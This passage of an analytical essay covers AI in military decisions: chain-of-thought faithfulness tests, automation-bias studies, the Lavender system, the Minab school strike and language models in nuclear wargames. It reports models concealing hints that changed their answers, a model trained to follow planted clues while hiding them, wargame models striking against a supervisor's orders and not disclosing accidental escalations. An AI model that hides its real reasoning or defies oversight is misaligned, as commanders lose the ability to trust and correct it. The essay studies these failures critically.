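Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and there is little reason to expect their advice to be worse. The result is evidence against the view that a machine's moral reasoning must sound hollow. But the ratings measure how the advice struck readers, as the word "perceived" in the title indicates. Readers may have liked a reassuring tone, and they can prefer an answer that is wrong.

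The setting also leaves out much of what judgment involves. By the time a letter reaches the columnist, its writer has noticed that something is morally troubling, chosen which facts to mention and turned them into a question. An analyst watching a drone feed has to do all of this herself.

### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An officer would naturally read it as a record of how the model reached its recommendation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it shows what produced the answer, and they often test this by planting a hint in the prompt.

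A tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. The tester then asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the added remark is the likely cause, and the model's written reasoning should mention it. If the model gives only reasons from the subject matter, it has left out what probably changed its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a large version of this test, with 12 models, 498 questions and six types of hint. A hint counted as influencing the model only if the model switched to the answer the hint pointed to. This happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs with a hint, or about 29%. Two independent systems then checked whether the model's written reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

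Some of those changes may be due to chance. A model can give different answers to the same question on different days, and it will sometimes switch to C at random. The test would then penalize the model for not acknowledging a hint that had no effect. Repeated runs without the hint can show how often the model switches to C by chance.

The best-known rates come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. One type of hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned this in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a planted clue to a wrong answer. It learned to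 follow the clue almost every time, but in five of the six settings its written reasoning mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time.

Both named models date from early 2025 and newer ones have surpassed them, so the rates for whatever model an army uses now could be better or worse. The army would need figures for its own model, measured on military reports instead of exam questions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what such tests measure, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since every explanation leaves something out. For example, the professor's remark might lead the model to look harder at C, find good grounds for it and answer C because of them. The chain of thought would be incomplete, but it would still describe steps that led to the answer. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that the model relied on it.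 The evidence comes from three small models, the largest with eight billion parameters (numbers adjusted in training), so it may not apply to the models armies would want.

This defence works well for a model answering exam questions, but it is less reassuring to an officer who has to approve a strike. If the recommendation changed because a colonel had remarked that the suspect looked guilty, the officer needs to know that. An explanation that mentions only the video will mislead her, even if every sentence in it is true.

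People fail similar tests. For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence of judgment in either people or models, but an unfaithful one doesn't show that a model lacks judgment unless it shows the same of people. Models are easier to test in one way, because a tester can run the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human officer.

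Even if an explanation accurately describes a model's reasoning, that reasoning could rest on the wrong facts. A model can also write down a risk and then disregard it, as some have in simulated nuclear crises.

### A man digging beside a road at night

In an invented case, a drone's infrared camera shows a man digging beside a road at 2:10 a.m., with a bag next to him. An army convoy will use the road at dawn, and a bomb exploded three kilometres away last week. An officer asks a language model what the man is doing and which weapon to use.

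The model's answer is that the man is probably burying a bomb. It accurately cites the hour, the road, the bag, last week's attack and the way he keeps looking up. It rates the risk to other people as low, correctly citing that nobody else is within a hundred metres, and recommends firing a small missile before he leaves.

But the farmers in this district share an irrigation channel, and the man's turn for water starts at two. A patrol recorded the rota in the spring, in a report about a quarrel over a well. The model never retrieved that report, so the explanation the officer reads omits the rota but seems complete. Davidovic compares a person in this position with a prosecutor. The police tell her that the accused was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but not that a video supports his alibi. She charges him by mistake, mainly because of what the police left out.

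Staff could test for omissions like this by putting the rota in the model's files and checking whether the model finds it and lowers its estimate. They could do the same with burials, cable repairs and other reasons people dig at night. But they can only test for facts they have thought of, so a model that passes may still miss something specific to the next district.

The model also settled an ambiguity too early. Its first sentence called the digging "emplacement", a military term for putting a bomb in place, and it then interpreted every later detail to fit. It took the man's glances as watching for patrols, though a farmer who hears a drone will look up too. Arkin saw this habit of fitting evidence to an early conclusion in the crew of the USS Vincennes, and hoped machines would avoid it. An agent with a memory could make the problem worse. Davidovic describes one that raises its threat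 assessment because a similar pattern in its memory came before an ambush. That is sensible if the pattern is a real sign of danger, but an officer who sees only the new assessment can't easily tell whether it is.

This failure is the easiest of the three to test for. Staff can describe the same footage as "digging", "emplacing" and "clearing a ditch", and see whether the estimate changes. They can plant a hint, such as a sergeant's opinion that the man is a bomber, and check whether the explanation mentions its influence. If they have old footage and now know what each person was doing, they can also check whether about 80% of the cases the model rated 80% likely to be bombs were bombs.

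Now suppose that he really is burying a bomb. The officer asked which weapon to use, and the model recommended one. Neither raised the possibility of holding fire. The convoy could wait or take another road while engineers dig up the bomb in daylight. The drone could follow the man home, perhaps to whoever makes the bombs. Even where the law would allow a strike, a soldier might spare him out of mercy. If the officer had asked about waiting, the model would probably have set out all these options in seconds.

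Instructing the model to consult a person whenever it is uncertain might not help. Davidovic points out that an agent of this kind interprets such rules itself, so it decides when to ask. Once it has classed the digging as emplacement, it may no longer treat the case as uncertain.

Staff could partly test for this failure by sending the model requests that mention only weapons and counting how often it suggests waiting. This would expose a model that never does. But its developers could soon train it to add "consider holding fire" to every answer, and a perfect score would then not show that it had weighed waiting in the case at hand. A better test would vary the facts, so that in one version the convoy can wait and in another a bus full of people is about to reach the bomb, and check whether the advice changes to fit.

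No test can show that the model would produce the right question in a situation its testers never imagined. The same is true of a young lieutenant, but her commander has other grounds for trusting her, namely that she doesn't want to kill a farmer and knows she will be held accountable if she does.

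## Whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation has decided

Suppose the officer reads the model's answer about the man digging beside the road and approves the missile. Her name goes on the order, and the software counts as decision support because a person took the last step. But she has made a decision only if she would have questioned a bad recommendation, for example by asking for the patrol reports or waiting ten minutes, instead of approving whatever was on the screen. If so, the approval is her own judgment even when she agrees with the model. This is roughly the tracking condition, applied to the person instead of the weapon.

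A log of approvals doesn't show whether an officer judged a recommendation for herself or simply accepted it, because she presses the same button either way. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people bad advice and counting how often they follow it.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead one to question it. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, mention two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, killed three people. The system had failed to track targets and tell friend from foe correctly, and its crews normally left it on automatic settings.

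People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the USS Vincennes incident as an example, because the crew overrode a combat system that had correctly classified the airliner. Telling crews to distrust their screens might therefore prevent some accidents caused by automation bias but lead to more caused by algorithm aversion. Better software doesn't solve the problem either, since Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking it.

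### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were flying armed drones and that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether the symbol was enemy or civilian. A robot gave its own answer, and the participant kept or changed their first answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

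The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Its answers were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time, regardless of who was right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answer was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
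| Final answer was correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second experiment, people still changed their answers 65.1% of the time in response to a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. The text-box result matters because military software looks much more like that than like a humanoid.

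Some of this deference was reasonable. People who changed their answers had been less sure of them, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to listen to a better-informed partner. But participants were wrong to think the robot was better informed, and they never saw any results that could have corrected them. Their only clue was how often it disagreed with them. A person who is right 70% of the time and an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time will disagree in about 34% of rounds. If either is guessing, the expected rate is 50%. Over 12 rounds, that is a difference of about two disagreements, which few people would notice.

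Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task, which tested memory, doesn't resemble real military target identification. The participants weren't selected for military experience. There was no human adviser for comparison, so some participants might have deferred to any partner who seemed competent. Participants were more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the killing seriously, but they still followed the robot most of the time.

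### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds to look. Participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

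Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices are wary, that people who know a little trust AI too much, and that people who know a lot have learned its limits. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes for the better, so they measure reliance rather than error. Very few participants scored highly on knowledge, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both factual questions about AI correctly.

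In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

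Both are far below the two-thirds that Holbrook and colleagues found, probably because these participants could check the advice by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared.

It is less clear that West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage, because the public took the test in 2022 and chatbots had become commonplace by 2025. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an army that oversold its software could mislead these cadets too.

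Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the person's first answer, and a person who kept that answer didn't reject the advice.

People often express more scepticism about AI than they show when they use it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants questioned whether a program could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. But they may not have known what influenced them, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

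### Whether explanations help

Having the software give its reasons, an obvious remedy, can make people more likely to accept its advice whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people classified product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where people solving hard mazes followed wrong advice less often if the explanation made the proposed answer easier to check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, is consistent with both results. It found that the best designs push people to verify the output themselves, and that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can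 increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Measures like these reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. None of these experiments involved soldiers choosing targets, so the size of the effect in war is uncertain.

In the case of the man beside the road, links to each report the model used would help the officer more than another paragraph of reasons, because she could read the reports herself. The links still wouldn't show her the irrigation rota, which the model never retrieved.

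### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Commanders approved its widespread use after staff checked a sample of its results and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, officers often checked only that the target was a man.

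The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* report, Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

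The army thus acknowledges that Lavender exists, but the time per approval and the error rate come from the officers' accounts. The army has not published figures that would settle either. Even if the 10% error rate is right, it covers only people wrongly marked as militants, not relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the system had marked correctly.

On either account, the person approving a strike may have had little left to decide. An officer who checks only that a target is a man will reject women but approve any man, including the wrong one. If commanders instead set an acceptable level of confidence, they made a real decision, but before any particular name came up. Supporters of autonomous weapons would count this as judgment exercised in advance. It is harder to reconcile with the army's assurance that analysts examined each case for themselves.

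### A hundred recommendations, ten of them wrong

Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. If a reviewer rejects five of the wrong targets and approves the rest, one strike in 19 is wrong instead of one in 10. The people at the five targets she rejected are alive because of her, so she is more than a rubber stamp.

To know whether a reviewer is exercising judgment, an army has to count the good recommendations she rejects as well as the bad ones she stops. Suppose ten of 100 recommended strikes are wrong. A reviewer who decided each one by tossing a coin would, on average, catch five of the errors, but he would also reject 45 correct recommendations, and one in ten of the strikes he approved would still be wrong.

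Adding a second reviewer may not help much. Suppose the first reviewer misses five wrong targets. A second reviewer whose errors are independent would miss only two or three of those, but if both read the same file and it lacks a fact they need, the second will probably miss all five.

Volume makes this harder. At 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 are wrong, and 50 of those would be approved at the first reviewer's standard. Spending ten minutes on each recommendation would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in under six hours, but would probably catch far fewer errors. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) gives the example of a pilot supervising armed drones, who might miss a civilian aircraft wrongly listed as a target in the rush of combat.

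Armies buy these systems partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A cell that small has far fewer people who might know that a building has changed hands.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026).

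*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot (RTÉ).

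The role of Anthropic's Claude is less certain. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. But Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) states that one published description of Claude's role appears inaccurate. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the bombing campaign despite a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

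The origin of the mistake is clearer. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and was walled off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, says that satellite pictures showed a playground and sports markings. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed it as a military facility.

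According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026), officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

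These findings come from unnamed officials. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings. In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way, while sources told reporters that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. A UN-backed fact-finding mission publicly concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime.

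No published evidence shows that software chose the school on its own. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. But if the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, part of the human mistake was assuming that the software would warn them, so blaming humans doesn't rule out a role for the software. Kahn and colleagues say their experiment could not measure this kind of mistake, an error of omission. Holbrook's study didn't measure it either, because the robot always gave participants an answer.

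Admiral Cooper's assurance may also be true. Someone with full legal authority may have approved every target that day, but an approval based on an outdated file did not protect the children. Nothing about this target required a quick decision. The school had been there for years and had its own website, so an analyst could probably have found it in an hour.

### How agents could move the decision upstream

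The Minab case suggests that the decisive mistake can happen long before anyone approves a strike. Davidovic argues that this will become normal if language-model agents take over merging battlefield data and managing forces. She identifies four features that make agents useful for this work and argues that each takes a decision away from people.

| Feature | What makes it useful | What the agent now decides |
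|---|---|---|
| Initiative | It sends another sensor when a picture is unclear, without asking anyone | When there is enough evidence, and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | It connects a note about vehicles near a tree line with heat readings from the night before | What the evidence means, and what its own instructions mean |
| Goal-directedness | Told to keep control of the air over a sector, it sets smaller goals and reorders them when a new aircraft appears | What the commander's order requires now |
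| Dynamic memory | It recalls that shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time, and adjusts the confidence it requires | Which past cases matter |

Davidovic describes these changes as a loss of two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. Epistemic authority is the right and duty to form the beliefs those choices depend on. An officer may lose most of both kinds of authority and still have the formal power to approve a strike.

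People want human judgment in lethal decisions for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, dignity and stable institutions, and they disagree about where in the kill chain it belongs. But she thinks they should all accept, at a minimum, that human judgment must be one of the main parts of the explanation for why a target was struck. Data fusion and intelligence analysis usually explain why an army hit one target and not another. If AI agents do that work using their own initiative and interpretation, human judgment no longer explains the choice, and the minimum isn't met. She concludes that armies can't justifiably use such agents for these tasks in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

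### Testing, oversight and the final decision

Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people already exercised judgment when they developed and tested the agent, and that many policy proposals accept judgment exercised before deployment. She agrees that people needn't decide at every step, but replies that when an outcome is far enough removed from their judgment, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain it, because the agent has divided the order into its own smaller goals and changed the plan as its memory grew.

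This reply is convincing for an agent that carries its memory from one mission to the next, because the agent may no longer behave like the version that engineers tested. An army could partly avoid this problem by clearing the memory before each mission. The reply also depends on what needs explaining. A commander's order explains why the agent attacked trucks on this road, but perhaps no human decision explains why it chose these particular trucks. That choice matters less if the commander has confined the agent to a short stretch of road that civilians have left, because almost any truck there will be military. The objection therefore works for narrow missions, as does the argument for judging in advance, but not for an agent that manages a whole front.

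The second objection is that people could supervise agents in real time. Davidovic grants that real oversight would satisfy some people who insist on human judgment. But she argues that an agent sifts too much data too quickly for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI tool to watch it, and that tool would interpret things too. The supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether the trucks carried soldiers.

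Staff probably could not watch everything the agent does, but they could take one recommendation in fifty and reconstruct it from the raw data without seeing the agent's conclusion. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would check 20. If the agent was wrong 10% of the time, they would expect to find two errors, and would have about a 12% chance of finding none. Regular checks would help a commander decide whether to keep using the agent. They would not protect people wrongly targeted in the other 980 cases, so they are closer to testing the agent than to deciding on its recommendations.

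Armies would probably rely most on the third objection, that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with her example of the prosecutor who signs a charge after the police have left out an alibi. The omission explains the charge better than the signature does. She argues that, likewise, an officer who reasons only about data an AI agent has selected isn't exercising judgment in any substantive sense.

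The comparison doesn't fully support her conclusion. The police officer is a person, so human judgment did determine the outcome, though it wasn't the prosecutor's. Commanders have always depended on what their subordinates chose to pass on, and few people would say that those commanders decided nothing. With an AI agent, nobody chose to leave out the alibi, so nobody can explain the omission or answer for it. That is a loss of responsibility, but it doesn't show that the approving officer's judgment is worthless.

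The Minab strike supports only part of Davidovic's argument. The outdated database explains the strike better than the final approval does, as she would predict. But people left the database out of date, and an agent that could search both systems might have found the analyst's note.

Courts also have a remedy that her example leaves out, a defense lawyer whose job is to find the alibi. An army could give a separate team access to the raw data and have it look for reasons not to strike. The approving officer would then have two accounts to choose between, and her choice would explain much more of the outcome. If the officer has neither such a team nor the time to look for herself, Davidovic's reply largely holds, because the officer can reject a recommendation only if it looks wrong from what she has been shown.

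Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. She wants policymakers to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it can't be effective, and calls nominal human involvement in such cases "window-dressing". She proposes instead new methods of testing, stronger oversight, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. But a government could use this advice as an excuse to dismiss the reviewers and neglect her other proposals. That would do harm, because even the reviewer who caught only half the errors prevented five wrongful strikes.

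One of her proposals would put some safeguards in ordinary code, so that the agent doesn't interpret those rules itself. For example, a few lines could block any strike on a building until a named person had examined a picture of it taken within the past month, which at Minab would have shown a playground.

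## How language models behaved in simulated nuclear crises

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no past cases to compare with a language model's decisions about nuclear escalation. Instead, they use wargames, simulated conflicts in which each player makes decisions for one side.

### Two experiments from 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first such experiments in 2024. They had five language models play "nation agents", each making decisions for one of eight countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simulations, which began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and ran for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, and they tended to start arms races. Their escalation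 followed no predictable pattern.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agents' actions were mostly peaceful. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models produced some, so a few dozen trial runs of a model might not include any. The paper reports similar results from a 2025 experiment with 12 later models, in which nuclear strikes sometimes went ahead against a supervisor's orders.

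Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the scenario was framed.

### Payne's game

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, thought games like these were too simple to show how reputation and trust develop. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had models play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in games of up to 40 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

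The two invented countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads but a small army, and a cautious young president who worries about looking weak. State Beta has 347 warheads, nearly nine times as many army divisions, and a premier described in the briefing as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. The models took turns leading each country. A scenario gave the two sides something to fight over, such as a mineral deposit or the loyalty of allies.

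Each turn had four steps:

1. Reflection: each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own ability to forecast.
2. Forecast: it predicted the opponent's next move and said how confident it was.
3. Decision: it announced an intention in public and chose an action in private. These could differ, so a model could bluff.
4. Result: both actions took effect at once. Territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and it moved further the bigger the gap. A lead of five points won the game outright.

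The models chose from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. They saw each action's name and description, but not the numerical value the program used to score it.

| Part of the ladder | Number of actions | Hidden values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender; a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | All forces return to where they were before the crisis |
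| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Sanctions; a full-scale ground assault |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | A nuclear test; a tactical strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes; a threat to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The program told only that model that the change was an accident.

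### How often they used nuclear weapons

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets in the area of fighting, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland and cities. Payne counted how often each model reached each level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
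| Games won against other models | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Each model led a country 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so the figures in the first row amount to 12, 11 and nine times. All three are notably high. The largest difference between them, three out of 14, is small and could easily be due to chance.

The percentages may still overstate how often the models decided to use a nuclear weapon. "Tactical use" covers every action with a value of 450 or more, and two of these, at 850 and 950, are threats. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would count as having used tactical weapons. The percentages also include actions that the accident rule raised, at least for strategic nuclear war and presumably for the lower levels too.

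### Where the "95%" comes from

The best-known number from the study is 95%, but reports differ on what it measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, but the article quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* also applies it to use.

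In 95% of the games in Payne's paper (20 of 21), both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. At least one side also reached the level that Payne counts as tactical use in 95% of games. The one game without tactical use must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for all 40 turns without either side going beyond the mildest nuclear signal.

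The share of games with nuclear use is higher than any single model's rate of use because a game counts even if only one side uses nuclear weapons. Models led a country 42 times in total and reached the tactical nuclear level in 32 of those cases (76%).

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

In the nine games with no deadline other than the 40-turn limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost to every other model it faced. It reached the tactical level only one of the six times it led a country. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 played in eight of these, reached the tactical level in all eight, and won six.

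In one of these games, the two countries were competing for mineral rights that would all go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a tactical strike and won.

This difference is much harder to attribute to chance than the one between the models. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split as lopsided as one in six against eight in eight would occur less than 1% of the time. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, so GPT-5.2 might have been responding to the threats rather than the deadline. In one scenario the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it planned to overthrow the government and execute its leaders.

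Payne acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the two, but he reports that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose to de-escalate even when told that survival depended on striking first. That supports his reading, but a proper test would run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline. Either way, an army that tested GPT-5.2 only in slow-moving crises would learn little about how it behaves in urgent ones.

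### All-out war by accident

According to the table, GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war in two games (14%), the highest rate of the three models, but it did not choose that action in either game. In the first-strike scenario, it chose a final warning, one rung below strategic nuclear war, and the accident rule raised the action to the top rung. In the scenario about the government's survival, it chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule raised this three rungs to strategic nuclear war, an attack on cities. Some of the paper's footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

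Gemini was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Its instructions for that scenario included the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and stated that success required decisive nuclear action. Its choice, though catastrophic, was therefore close to what the instructions called for.

The program caused the accidental escalations at random, and they happened in 86% of games. In at least one press report, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs mistakenly took this figure to mean that the models had gone further than their own reasoning recommended.

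After an accidental escalation, none of the models ever told the other side that it had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the accident, reasoning that an opponent who thought them reckless might back down. Their opponents generally took accidents for deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, a message saying that a launch was a mistake might be the best chance of stopping a war, and a leader would want an adviser that at least suggested sending one.

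### Why nobody made a concession

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the most conciliatory action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

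The rules of the game provide a simpler explanation. Territory always moved towards the side that escalated more, so conceding usually meant losing territory. The models could not trade a withdrawal for a peace treaty, and no result counted as good for both sides. In such a game, a competent player would almost never concede. The finding would be far more worrying if the models had rejected a settlement that left both countries better off.

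The rules also rewarded nuclear escalation directly. In Claude's game against itself, one side was almost four points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it won immediately by threatening its opponent's cities while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat. The territory changed hands because of the difference between the two actions, whether or not the threat intimidated anyone. Payne limited the value of threats to cities by scoring them as ordinary nuclear threats until one side had used a nuclear weapon, but this gave players a reason to use one.

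All-out nuclear war ended the game in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. If only one side chose it, that side's forces suffered losses, but it could win by destroying its rival's capital. The scoring did not count the millions of dead.

Payne concludes that willingness to escalate mattered more than military strength, and treats this as a challenge to the theory that stronger states prevail. That result is hard to interpret because the scoring shifted territory mainly according to how far each side escalated. But the scoring doesn't explain everything the models did, since GPT-5.2 played under the same rules in the games without deadlines and mostly held back while it lost.

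### How opponents responded to nuclear threats

Payne also measured how often opponents de-escalated on the turn after a nuclear-level action, meaning a nuclear signal or anything above it. They did so in 25% of 268 cases, and in 18% of cases where the action was at the tactical level or higher. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short summary for the public, mistakenly gives the 25% figure for tactical use. An appendix to the paper gives a rate of 14% (four of 28 cases) for the tactical level.

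Payne takes these low figures as evidence that nuclear threats rarely deter, but he doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after a conventional attack or a diplomatic protest. A rate of 10% would mean that nuclear threats worked better than anything else the models tried, while a rate of 40% would mean that they made de-escalation less likely.

### Naming a risk and taking it anyway

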